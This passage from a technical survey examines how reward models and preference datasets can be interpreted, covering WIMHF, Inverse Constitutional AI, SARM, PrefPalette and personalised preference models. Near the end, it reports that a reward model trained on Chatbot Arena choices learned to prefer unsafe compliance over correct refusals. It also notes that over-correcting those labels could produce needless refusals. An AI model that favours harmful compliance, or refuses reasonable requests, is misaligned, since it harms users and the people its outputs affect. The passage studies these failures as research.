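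A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability. WIMHF is useful for spotting this risk, because a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. To find out whether people object to the topic or to its irrelevance, a researcher would have to vary the two separately.

Some descriptions are too vague to support even a correlational claim. In PRISM, WIMHF found a feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions, with an effect of +5 points. Another feature, described as avoiding personal opinions and using a neutral, informational tone, had an effect of −8 points. Both descriptions passed the test. The features must differ, but a developer who read only the descriptions could not tell how, or whether to make a chatbot more neutral.

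The features do not seem to be accidents of training. When the team repeated the process on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with a different random starting point, most features had a close counterpart. It is less certain what the features mean and why they predict choices.

### Hand-written features and discovered ones

Automatic discovery is worth doing only if it finds factors people would not have thought to list. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) provide a list for comparison. They wrote 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, sufficient detail and bias, and added length as a fourteenth. A language model scores each response from 1 to 10 on one written feature at a time. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each of the 14 features from human choices between two responses, using the differences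 between the responses' scores.

Go and colleagues tested the model by having it pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt. Anthropic's Claude 2 then compared that response with one chosen at random from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, Claude 2 preferred the model's pick 81.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 scored the features, and 74.2% when the smaller Flan-T5-XL did. For a black-box reward model built on Flan-T5-XL and trained on the same choices, the figure was 58.8%.

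Another of their experiments suggests that most of the advantage over the black box came from asking a language model how helpful a response was, which is an overall judgement, rather than from splitting quality into attributes. With Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness score alone, the figure was 70.7%, compared with 75.4% for six features and 74.2% for all 14. These figures have standard errors of about three points, so the gain from the other 13 features could be chance.

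The weights also depended on which language model scored the features. For the same human choices, readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's scores and −0.120 with Flan-T5-XL's. The scores could also be wrong. GPT-3.5 gave an above-average factuality score to an HH-RLHF response that attributed the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" and dated it to the late 18th century. Newer models would presumably catch this error.

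In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) compared these hand-written features with ones that a program discovered. GPT-4o contrasts each text in a dataset with five others and proposes features that set it apart. After removing near-duplicates, the program builds a list one feature at a time. At each step, it gives a smaller language model the features of each text and measures how well that model can predict the text's words. It then adds whichever feature improves the predictions most.

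The researchers applied this to 1,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), the dataset behind WIMHF's Reddit results. GPT-4 scored responses on the discovered features, and the researchers fitted a preference model in the same way as Go and colleagues. They measured how often it predicted human choices, and how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the response it picked to a random one:

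| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

With 14 features each, the hand-written list predicted choices 3.4 points more accurately than the program's list on HH-RLHF, and the two were level on SHP. The program needed 50 features to come close on HH-RLHF and to lead by two points on SHP. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 discovered features raised accuracy but lowered the win rate of the selected responses from 68.5% to 55%.

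The comparison understates what discovery could do, because the program looked for features using only the preferred responses. A feature that preferred and rejected responses usually share can help to reconstruct a text without helping to predict which response people choose. The hand-written list also had an advantage because it included helpfulness. The table compares the two lists with each other, so it can't show whether the hand-written one missed something important. A researcher could test that by adding the discovered features to the hand-written ones and checking whether predictions improved.

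### Asking a language model for the reasons

A simpler way to find unlisted factors is to show a language model a pair of responses, reveal which one a person chose, and ask why. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this and then test the answers. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. The inverse problem is to start with the judgements and recover a short list of principles:

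$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n.$$

Here $p_o$ is the set of original choices, $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices that language model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles.

A language model first proposes several principles for each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then uses each of these principles to choose a response from every pair, or marks the principle as not relevant to that pair. The algorithm discards principles that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs or that predict people's preferences wrongly more often than correctly, and puts the best remaining principles in the constitution.

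Testing a constitution is difficult because language models' choices already match many human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a dataset with choices from several people for each pair of responses, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices, so that the algorithm had to learn principles favoring the responses people had rejected. On pairs the algorithm had not seen, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one, so the principles did carry information about the choices. But 27% agreement with the reversed choices implies about 73% agreement with the original ones, so the few written principles reproduced the reversed choices less well than GPT-4o reproduced the original ones without any.

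The method can also measure particular biases. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting a response with a numbered list. Among pairs where GPT-4o mini labeled it relevant, the principle matched people's choices 73.4% of the time in AlpacaEval, 71.6% in PRISM and 62.3% in Chatbot Arena. Selecting the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of choices in Chatbot Arena, where the model labeled this principle relevant to 97.1% of pairs. Overly long responses can't be that common, so the model probably just picked the longer response in each pair. If so, the result shows a mild preference for longer responses, which is less surprising than a preference for overly long ones.

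WIMHF's developers compared the two methods by taking the ten strongest features from each on five datasets. When they put all 20 features for a dataset into one regression, 34 of WIMHF's 50 features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 were statistically significant predictors of preference. In Chatbot Arena, Inverse Constitutional AI missed both the preference against refusals and the preference for Markdown formatting, and its principles tended to be broader. But its 21 significant features added predictive information that WIMHF's top ten lacked. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight of its features were significant, compared with four of WIMHF's.

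The comparison favours WIMHF in one respect. The regression used the autoencoder's exact values for WIMHF's features, but for the other method it used a language model's judgments of which response better fitted each principle. A WIMHF feature can therefore predict choices well even if its written description is poor. Developers who want an explanation need the description to be accurate, so it would be fairer to score both methods using only the written descriptions and principles.

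Findeis and colleagues caution that different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that a principle can fit choices even if it wasn't anyone's reason for making them.

### A short list of reasons for 18,319 choices

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) claim that a small set of categories covers most human preferences. They had GPT-4o explain each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena in a few short phrases, which gave 4,469 distinct preferences. GPT-4o then grouped these into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data, and these contained more than 89% of the original phrases.

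The most common categories were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%), relevance (15%), engagement (11%) and innovation (5%). GPT-4o could give several reasons for one choice. HelpSteer's coherence, correctness and verbosity attributes cover the first five categories reasonably well. Engagement and innovation have no counterpart in HelpSteer, but they resemble the humor and creativity ratings that NVIDIA's researchers dropped. Accuracy appears here but not in WIMHF's results, probably in part because this dataset still includes its technical questions.

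Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the 21 categories as capturing over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". The figure comes from counting phrases that GPT-4o wrote, and does not measure how well the categories predict choices or how people differ. GPT-4o also knew which response had won before it explained why, and could probably have produced a plausible reason for the opposite choice. The categories include both thoroughness and conciseness, so GPT-4o could give a reason whether the longer or the shorter response won. Researchers could test how much this matters by reversing some of the choices and checking whether GPT-4o's explanations become less convincing.

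The researchers checked GPT-4o's explanations with 50 raters. Each rater saw 20 pairs of responses, and for each pair they were told which response others had preferred and asked why. They could select several reasons from a list of GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four reasons taken from other pairs, and "other reason(s)". Raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, significantly more often than a random one, and selected "other" 8.35% of the time.

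Raters rarely chose "other", and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude from this that the categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences. But a rater who sees one plausible reason on the list has little incentive to look for another. The raters were also explaining someone else's choices, so their answers show which explanations sounded right to them.

### Building the features into a reward model

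The methods so far describe preference data, but a developer may instead want to know why a particular reward model gave a response its score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, argue that multi-attribute models don't explain this, because a correctness score is itself unexplained. These models also need expensive ratings. The paper's alternative, SARM, computes the reward directly from an autoencoder's features and learns from ordinary choices between responses.

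They first train a sparse autoencoder on general text, using hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. It has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers, which makes 65,536 for the 8-billion-parameter version. At most 192 of these are active for any one text. The researchers then throw away the language model's later layers and attach a single linear layer to the features:

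$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i} w_i\,z_i(x,y).$$

They train the weights $w_i$ and the remaining layers of the language model on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while keeping the autoencoder fixed. GPT-4o then reads passages that activate each feature and describes the feature. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

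Zhang and colleagues report that SARM outperformed conventional reward models on RewardBench 2. They also changed the weights of some safety-related features, which shifted scores substantially on the targeted data and hardly at all elsewhere.

SARM's scores have an advantage over WIMHF's regressions as explanations, because each score is exactly the sum of its features' contributions, $w_i z_i$. But they explain the reward model, which may have learned to reward something that people don't care about. The explanations also rely on GPT-4o's descriptions of the features, and up to 192 features can contribute to one score.

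As with ArmoRM's coefficients, a feature's large contribution doesn't explain a preference if it is the same in both responses' scores. A developer would need to look at the differences, $w_i\,[z_i(x,y_1)-z_i(x,y_2)]$. The largest differences might come from features that contribute little to either score but are active in only one response.

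## When people and datasets weigh the same attribute differently

Most of the models described so far give each attribute a single weight, or one that depends only on the prompt. This assumes that everyone who judges a response gives the attribute the same weight. If people differ, a model can include every attribute they respond to and still predict their choices badly.

### Opposed preferences that cancel out

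Suppose 100 people compare two answers that differ only in format, one with a bulleted list and one in paragraphs. Fifty of them choose the list 90% of the time, and the other fifty choose it 10% of the time. The list wins half the comparisons overall, so the Bradley-Terry weight on lists, which is the logarithm of the odds, is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, and format appears irrelevant. If each group were fitted separately, the weights would be $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$ for one and −2.2 for the other. A model that took each person's group as an input would predict 90% of the choices correctly, while the pooled model would predict only 50%, the same as chance.

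The pooled data would look the same if nobody cared about format and everyone chose at random. Comparing different people's choices doesn't distinguish these cases. Two people from the same group agree $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time and two from different groups agree 18% of the time, so two people picked at random agree about half the time. A researcher who estimated the noise ceiling from this agreement would conclude there was nothing to predict. Asking the same person twice would reveal the difference, because people with a real preference would repeat their choice 82% of the time.

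Opposing preferences can also cancel only partly. If 70 people like lists and 30 dislike them just as strongly, the list wins $0.7(0.9)+0.3(0.1)=66\%$ of comparisons and gets a weight of 0.66. That is less than a third of the right weight for the 70 people, and it has the wrong sign for the other 30.

In the earlier equation for a judgement, the weight $w_k(x)$ therefore needs to depend on the person $i$ as well:

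$$w_{k,i}(x)=\bar w_k(x)+d_{k,i}(x).$$

Here $\bar w_k$ is the average weight and $d_{k,i}$ is how far person $i$'s weight is from it. A pooled model can learn at most the average, and the individual differences look like noise.

Emoji may be a real case in which users' opposing preferences almost cancel out. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji. If tastes are normally distributed, the average taste is only a tenth of a standard deviation above zero, however strongly individual users feel. Only 9% of users prefer shorter responses, so a single weight on length has the wrong sign for far fewer people.

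Even accuracy matters much more to some users than to others. The same paper estimates that 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% estimate depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers, but a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer them fits the data equally well.

### The same feature in different datasets

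Opposed preferences also appear when researchers compare datasets. WIMHF learns a separate set of features for each dataset, so its developers chose some general ones and had GPT-5 mini mark which response in a pair had more of each. They did this for 10,000 pairs per dataset and estimated each feature's effect with length held constant. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports several effects that change sign:

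| Feature | Preferred in | Disliked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses negative consequences | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Dislike of an informal tone was the largest effect in PRISM. Developers often mix preference datasets, and these effects can then cancel out. If jokes raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 55% in one dataset and lower it to 45% in another of the same size, a model trained on both may learn to give jokes no weight.

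However, the opposite signs could come from differences in context rather than in raters' tastes. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects, and someone who enjoys a joke in a Reddit thread may not want one in an answer about abortion. Also, people wrote the Reddit responses, while language models wrote those in PRISM. If context explains the difference, a reward model can account for it by varying the attribute weights with the context.

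### Weights that depend on the community

PrefPalette does this for Reddit. A small model for each of its 19 attributes produces a hidden state $h_k$, and the preference model produces another, $h(x,y)$, from the post and comment. An attention mechanism then compares them to set the weights:

$$e_k=q^\top\tanh\big(W_1h_k+W_2h(x,y)+b_1\big)+b_2,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{e_k}}{\sum_j e^{e_j}}.$$

The model learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the vectors $q$ and $b_1$, and the number $b_2$. It adds the weighted sum of the attribute states to $h(x,y)$ and computes a score from the result. Li and colleagues average the weight $\alpha_k$ over the comments in a community to see which attributes matter there. In r/AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation (one of Schwartz's values) got the highest weights. Sarcasm and directness got the highest weights in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories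 about following instructions exactly, to spite whoever gave them.

These weights are always positive, so they measure importance but not direction. A high weight on sarcasm could mean that a community likes or dislikes it. To check the direction in r/AskHistorians, the researchers had four annotators compare 100 pairs of comments on each of three attributes, and measured verbosity by character count. The two attributes with high weights correlated positively with votes, and the two with low weights had near-zero or negative correlations.

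A simpler version of PrefPalette, which adds the attribute scores to the comment as text, averaged 84.0% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the full model. Context-dependent weights could have contributed at most 0.9 points in this comparison, and some of that gap may come from the full model's use of hidden states, which contain more information than scores.

The patterns may also be short-lived. Li and colleagues trained PrefPalette on comments from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. They also trained it to work without the attribute models by omitting those models' output increasingly often. Running it this way takes less compute, but leaves developers with no attribute weights to inspect.

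PrefPalette represents differences between communities, not between the people in them. It measures preference as upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment with 100 of each gets the same score as one with no votes.

### Differences between annotators

To study individual differences, researchers need responses that people disagree about. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers selected three of the responses to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balance between them. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

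In every country, most people's choices were on average near the balanced point, but many people were well to one side of it. Language models varied much less. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. In a dataset built from such sets, traditional values could get a weight near zero because people rarely had the chance to choose them.

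For their own dataset, Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked one model to write four responses with diverse values at the same time. The dataset records who made each choice, and many annotators made enough choices for WIMHF's developers to estimate a separate slope for each person:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_{j,i}\,z_j+\gamma\,\ell),\qquad \beta_{j,i}\sim\mathcal N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2).$$

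As before, $z_j$ is the difference in feature $j$ between the responses and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The slope $\beta_{j,i}$ is how much the feature matters to person $i$. Slopes vary around an average $\beta_j$ with standard deviation $\tau_j$, so a large $\tau_j$ means that people disagree about the feature. The table gives *What's In My Human Feedback?*'s estimates for the five features with the largest $\tau_j$ and one with a small $\tau_j$. The last column is a calculation from the normal distribution and is not in the paper:

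| Feature | Average slope | Standard deviation | Implied share with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts in prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
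| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

People disagreed far more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature. The paper estimates that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, close to the 19% that the normal distribution implies. The 39% for food means little, because nearly all the slopes are close to zero. If opposing preferences cancelled out completely, the average would be near zero and the standard deviation large. This isn't true of any of the five features that people disagreed about most, so pooled data would understate these preferences but still show them.

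WIMHF then tested whether knowing a person's taste in formatting helps predict their choices. It fitted a general model to annotators who had made few choices. For each of the others, it adjusted only the slope for paragraphs and lists, using up to 16 of the person's conversations, and predicted the choices in the rest. AUC rose by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but only one slope out of 32 was changed, and most annotators already agreed with the general model about lists.

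The slope for paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender, and the slope for sustainability varied with country and politics. These differences were statistically significant, but the paper gives only their p-values, not their sizes, so they may be too small to predict an individual's preferences.

Raters can also disagree because they use a scale differently. If one person's scores run from 20 to 80 and another's from 60 to 70, they may still rank every response in the same order. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrected for this by fitting a line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants:

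$$s_{ij}=\alpha_i\,r_j+\beta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $r_j$ is a shared reward model's score for response $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Few people rated enough responses to estimate a line reliably from their ratings alone, so the method pulls each person's line towards the average, more strongly when the estimate from that person's ratings is uncertain. The typical prediction error fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

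Accuracy at choosing between two responses stayed at 68.3% after the correction, because a line with a positive slope keeps a person's scores in the same order and only one participant had a negative slope. Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English could replace the individual lines. After adjustment for multiple tests, only gender was still related to the lines, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in the starting point $\beta_i$.

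### Why reading the prompt is not enough

ArmoRM's gating network also changes the weights with the context, but it can't represent differences between people because it reads only the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in score is

$$\Delta=\sum_k g_k(x)\,\big[a'_k(x,y_1)-a'_k(x,y_2)\big],$$

where $a'_k$ is the length-corrected score for attribute $k$. Nothing in this formula depends on who is choosing. If one person prefers $y_1$ and another prefers $y_2$, the combined Bradley-Terry loss is

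$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This loss is lowest at $\Delta=0$, where it equals 1.39. A two-point lead for either response raises it to 2.25. So the model does best by scoring the pair as a tie, even if each person's own choice never varies. More data or a larger gating network wouldn't help. The model can do better only when the prompt reveals something about the person, as a request for "no bullet points, please" does.

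Adding the rater's identity as an input would remove this limit, but the model would also have to allow an attribute's weight to be positive for some raters and negative for others. LoRe, a method that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, gives each annotator separate weights over a shared set of reward functions but doesn't allow negative weights. To serve both people who like lists and people who dislike them, LoRe would need one function that rewards lists and another that penalises them.

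### What a pooled model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when a reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices. They call the missing information hidden context, and it can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or the day of the week. Hidden context differs from a latent factor, which is a property of the response.

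They prove that pooled training with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose 55% of raters like formatting and 45% prefer to have little of it:

| Response | Rank for the 55% | Rank for the 45% | Average share of comparisons won |
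|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy formatting | 1 | 3 | 55% |
| Light formatting | 2 | 1 | 72.5% |
| No formatting | 3 | 2 | 22.5% |

Light formatting gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to no formatting and 45% of people prefer it to heavy formatting, even though the other 55% prefer heavy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring compromise responses over polarising ones.

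The result also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Without the unformatted response, heavy formatting would win. The 55% who prefer heavy formatting could also make it win by falsely ranking light formatting last. Light formatting's share would then fall to 45%, and heavy formatting would come first with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

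Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose leaving out the grants is worth 1 point to 80% of users, and including them is worth 10 points to the other 20%. Including them has the higher average value, 2 points against 0.8. But 80% of choices favor leaving them out, so the reward model learns to score responses without them higher.

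With enough data, a regression on ratings would learn the average values and include the grants. This is a reason to collect ratings, but only if a point means the same thing to every rater. Raj's results suggest that it doesn't, and a rater who uses the whole scale would have more influence on the average than one who stays near the middle.

The theorem is an idealisation. It assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds a limit on how bad the result can be. When people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, the best response's average value is at most

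$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner, where a larger $\beta$ means that people choose the response they value more with greater consistency. The limit is 1.17 for $\beta=1$ and 6.4 for $\beta=5$. Consistent raters therefore make the guarantee weaker, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$. They then calculated the share of variation that the text accounts for:

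$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb E[s^2]}.$$

HH-RLHF is a good test because raters judged one part of it by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. The value of $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. A second version of the model, which predicts a probability for each of several scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Both versions detected the conflict, but their values for the same data differ so much that a single $r^2$ is a poor measure of how much hidden context there is. A low value also doesn't show whether people disagreed, followed different instructions or chose carelessly.

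Anonymous choices may not contain enough information to separate these explanations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, if half of raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. The full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B would sometimes come first if the rankings were random but never does with these two groups.

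### Reward directions for new users

Decomposed Reward Models try to recover several kinds of preference from ordinary pairwise choices and then combine them for a new user. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with a frozen language model or reward model and about 550,000 preference pairs. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's:

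$$z=h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r).$$

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction $v_k$ becomes a separate reward, $r_k=v_k^\top h(x,y)$. For a new user, the method tests every direction on a few of that person's choices and gives more weight to those with a lower Bradley-Terry loss $\mathcal L_k$:

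$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\mathcal L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal L_j}}.$$

Luo and colleagues justify the method with an approximate link to the Bradley-Terry objective. When the score differences $v^\top z$ are small,

$$\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(v^\top z)\big]\approx-\log 2+\tfrac12\,v^\top\mathbb E[z]-\tfrac18\,v^\top\Sigma v,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[zz^\top].$$

If $z$ has mean zero and the length of $v$ is fixed, only the last term depends on $v$, and the directions where that term is stationary are the principal components.

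The link to principal component analysis is weaker than it looks, because the last term has a minus sign. This approximation therefore favours the direction with the *least* variation, while principal component analysis ranks the direction with the most variation first. The paper's derivation replaces the coefficient with an unspecified constant, so the sign doesn't appear. Assuming that $z$ averages zero also removes the middle term, which contains the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

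$\Sigma$ contains no information about which response people chose, because swapping the two responses in a pair turns $z$ into $-z$, and $(-z)(-z)^\top=zz^\top$. The directions describe how responses differ, much like WIMHF's features, and the user's choices determine which of them matter. This helps when people disagree about a difference, because their opposite choices don't cancel it out of $\Sigma$. But a direction can point the wrong way for a particular user, and since the weights are never negative, the method then needs the opposite direction, $-v_k$, too.

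Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 directions on five categories of preference from a benchmark called RPR. They compared the best direction for each category with an ordinary reward model that has a single output. With Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, the accuracies were:

| Category | Single output | Best of 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% |
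| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Humor and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% |

The comparison exaggerates the gains because the researchers picked the best direction using the same pairs they tested it on, and some categories have little more than 80 pairs. If 100 unrelated directions were no better than chance on 80 pairs, the best would still be right on about 64% of them. Chance can't explain the 96.4% for humor, but it could explain a gain of a few points. The best direction for humor also tied for best on user-friendliness, so calling it a humor score would be misleading.

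A fairer test used five examples from each category to weight the 100 principal components. Average accuracy with Gemma-2B rose from 71.4% for the single output to 90.0%. But 100 random directions weighted the same way reached 84.8%, achieving almost three quarters of that improvement. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, the single output scored 84.4%, the principal components 93.1%, and two sets of random directions 82.3% and 87.5%. Much of the benefit with the smaller model therefore came from having examples of what the "user" wanted, which the single output did not use. Each "user" in this test was also a category such as humor, whereas a real person may want humor in one conversation and scientific rigor in the next.

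## What to do when the attributes fall short

A developer may find that people like formatted responses and dislike hedging, but that the rated attributes cover neither. The developer can then collect ratings for the missing attributes, add a score that isn't tied to a named attribute, change the training data, or replace the fixed list of attributes with criteria drawn from people's written reasons for their preferences.

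### Adding the missing attributes

Adding an attribute keeps a reward model easy to interpret because each output still corresponds to a named attribute. The main expense is collecting new ratings, about 73,000 for one more attribute in a dataset the size of HelpSteer2. Some attributes are much cheaper to rate because a program can count headings and lists, and a language model can mark which of two responses hedges more.

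Developers can look for candidates for new attributes in ratings they already have. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes NVIDIA's later guidelines, under which helpfulness ratings should also reflect "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet". If two responses get the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but different scores for helpfulness, the difference may come from an uncaptured quality or from noise. Developers might be able to tell which from the rater's written explanation.

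Asking raters about a new attribute can change the judgement that the attribute is supposed to explain. For code prompts, the guidelines drew raters' attention to whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Raters used words about length or detail in 38.0% of the reasons they gave for their choices on these prompts, compared with 31.3% on general prompts. Wang and colleagues say the guidelines explain the gap, though the prompts and the raters also differed. A user who has never seen the guidelines may care less about comments, so an attribute that explains trained raters' choices may not explain other people's.

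### Adding a score without a name

A developer who mainly wants accurate predictions can keep an unrestricted preference head beside the attribute heads, as SMORM does. One way to combine them is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat a_k(x,y)+g(x,y),$$

where $g$ learns from people's choices and can reward anything that predicts them. This requires only preference pairs, which are easier to collect than ratings. The gain could be large, since even WIMHF's automatically discovered features missed about a third of the signal that a black-box reward model found.

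The drawback of $g$ is that it leaves part of every score unexplained. Suppose response A beats response B by 1.3 points, with correctness contributing 0.6, verbosity −0.2 and $g$ the remaining 0.9. The attributes account for only 0.4 points of the lead, or 31%.

Even that percentage depends on how the developer trained the model. Raising the weight on correctness by 0.5 and subtracting $0.5\,\hat a_{\text{correctness}}$ from $g$ leaves every score unchanged, so the same scores can be divided between the attributes and $g$ in many ways. Fitting the attribute weights first and then training $g$ on what remains gives a unique division, but the weights then also reflect the effects of any latent factors that correlate with the attributes.

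The unnamed score $g$ is still useful for finding what the attributes leave out. A developer can read the pairs in which $g$ reverses the ranking implied by the attributes and look for what the winning responses have in common. If the reward rises mainly through $g$ during policy training, the policy may be exploiting something nobody has identified.

### Correcting the preference data

Sometimes the missing factor is one that the developer doesn't want the model to learn. In Chatbot Arena, three of the five features with the largest effects on people's choices were potentially unsafe, and the strongest was a dislike of refusals. In the comparisons where this feature was most active, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

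*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports reversing up to 1,000 of these choices, starting with the pairs where the feature was strongest. The researchers then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on the safety tasks rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original model's 8.9% means it had learned to prefer unsafe responses.

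Accuracy on the other tasks, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval, so any loss was too small for the experiment to detect. The corrected model still failed more than half of the safety tasks.

Reversing labels takes little work because it requires no new ratings. The developer still can't see how the reward model arrives at its scores, but can describe the change to the data in one sentence and undo it later.

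The researchers also recalculated Chatbot Arena's ranking of language models with the reversed labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Dropping doubtful labels is a milder correction. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs on which raters disagreed most. Putting these pairs back lowered their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using every rater's choice, instead of the three that agreed most, lowered it further, to 92.3%.

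### Who decides that a preference is an error

The people who voted against refusals in Chatbot Arena wanted their requests fulfilled and chose the responses that did so, which was not necessarily a mistake. A developer who reverses their choices is overruling them to protect others. This may be right, but the justification has to come from outside the preference data, such as from the law or a policy that the developer has published and is willing to defend.

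Some cases are harder to judge than toxic requests. Chatbot Arena's users also disliked responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and this effect remained after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. *What's In My Human Feedback?* counts the preference as potentially unsafe, but a company that makes a fiction-writing tool for adults might consider it legitimate.

The number of labels the developer reverses also matters. The feature for refusals was active in 16% of Chatbot Arena's pairs, and some of those refusals were probably unnecessary. Reversing all of these labels could teach a model to refuse reasonable requests.

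Sensible choices can also produce a preference that looks like an error. The people in Community Alignment who rejected advice about sustainability had mostly asked about something else. Reversing their choices would teach a reward model to favor irrelevant advice. Adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant would be better, so the model can learn when such advice is relevant.

A developer can accommodate a minority preference rather than treat it as an error. For example, some Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, and a developer can personalize that one feature for them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* recommends personalizing low-risk features such as formatting, but not political ones, where personalization could create echo chambers.

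### Written reasons in NVIDIA's datasets

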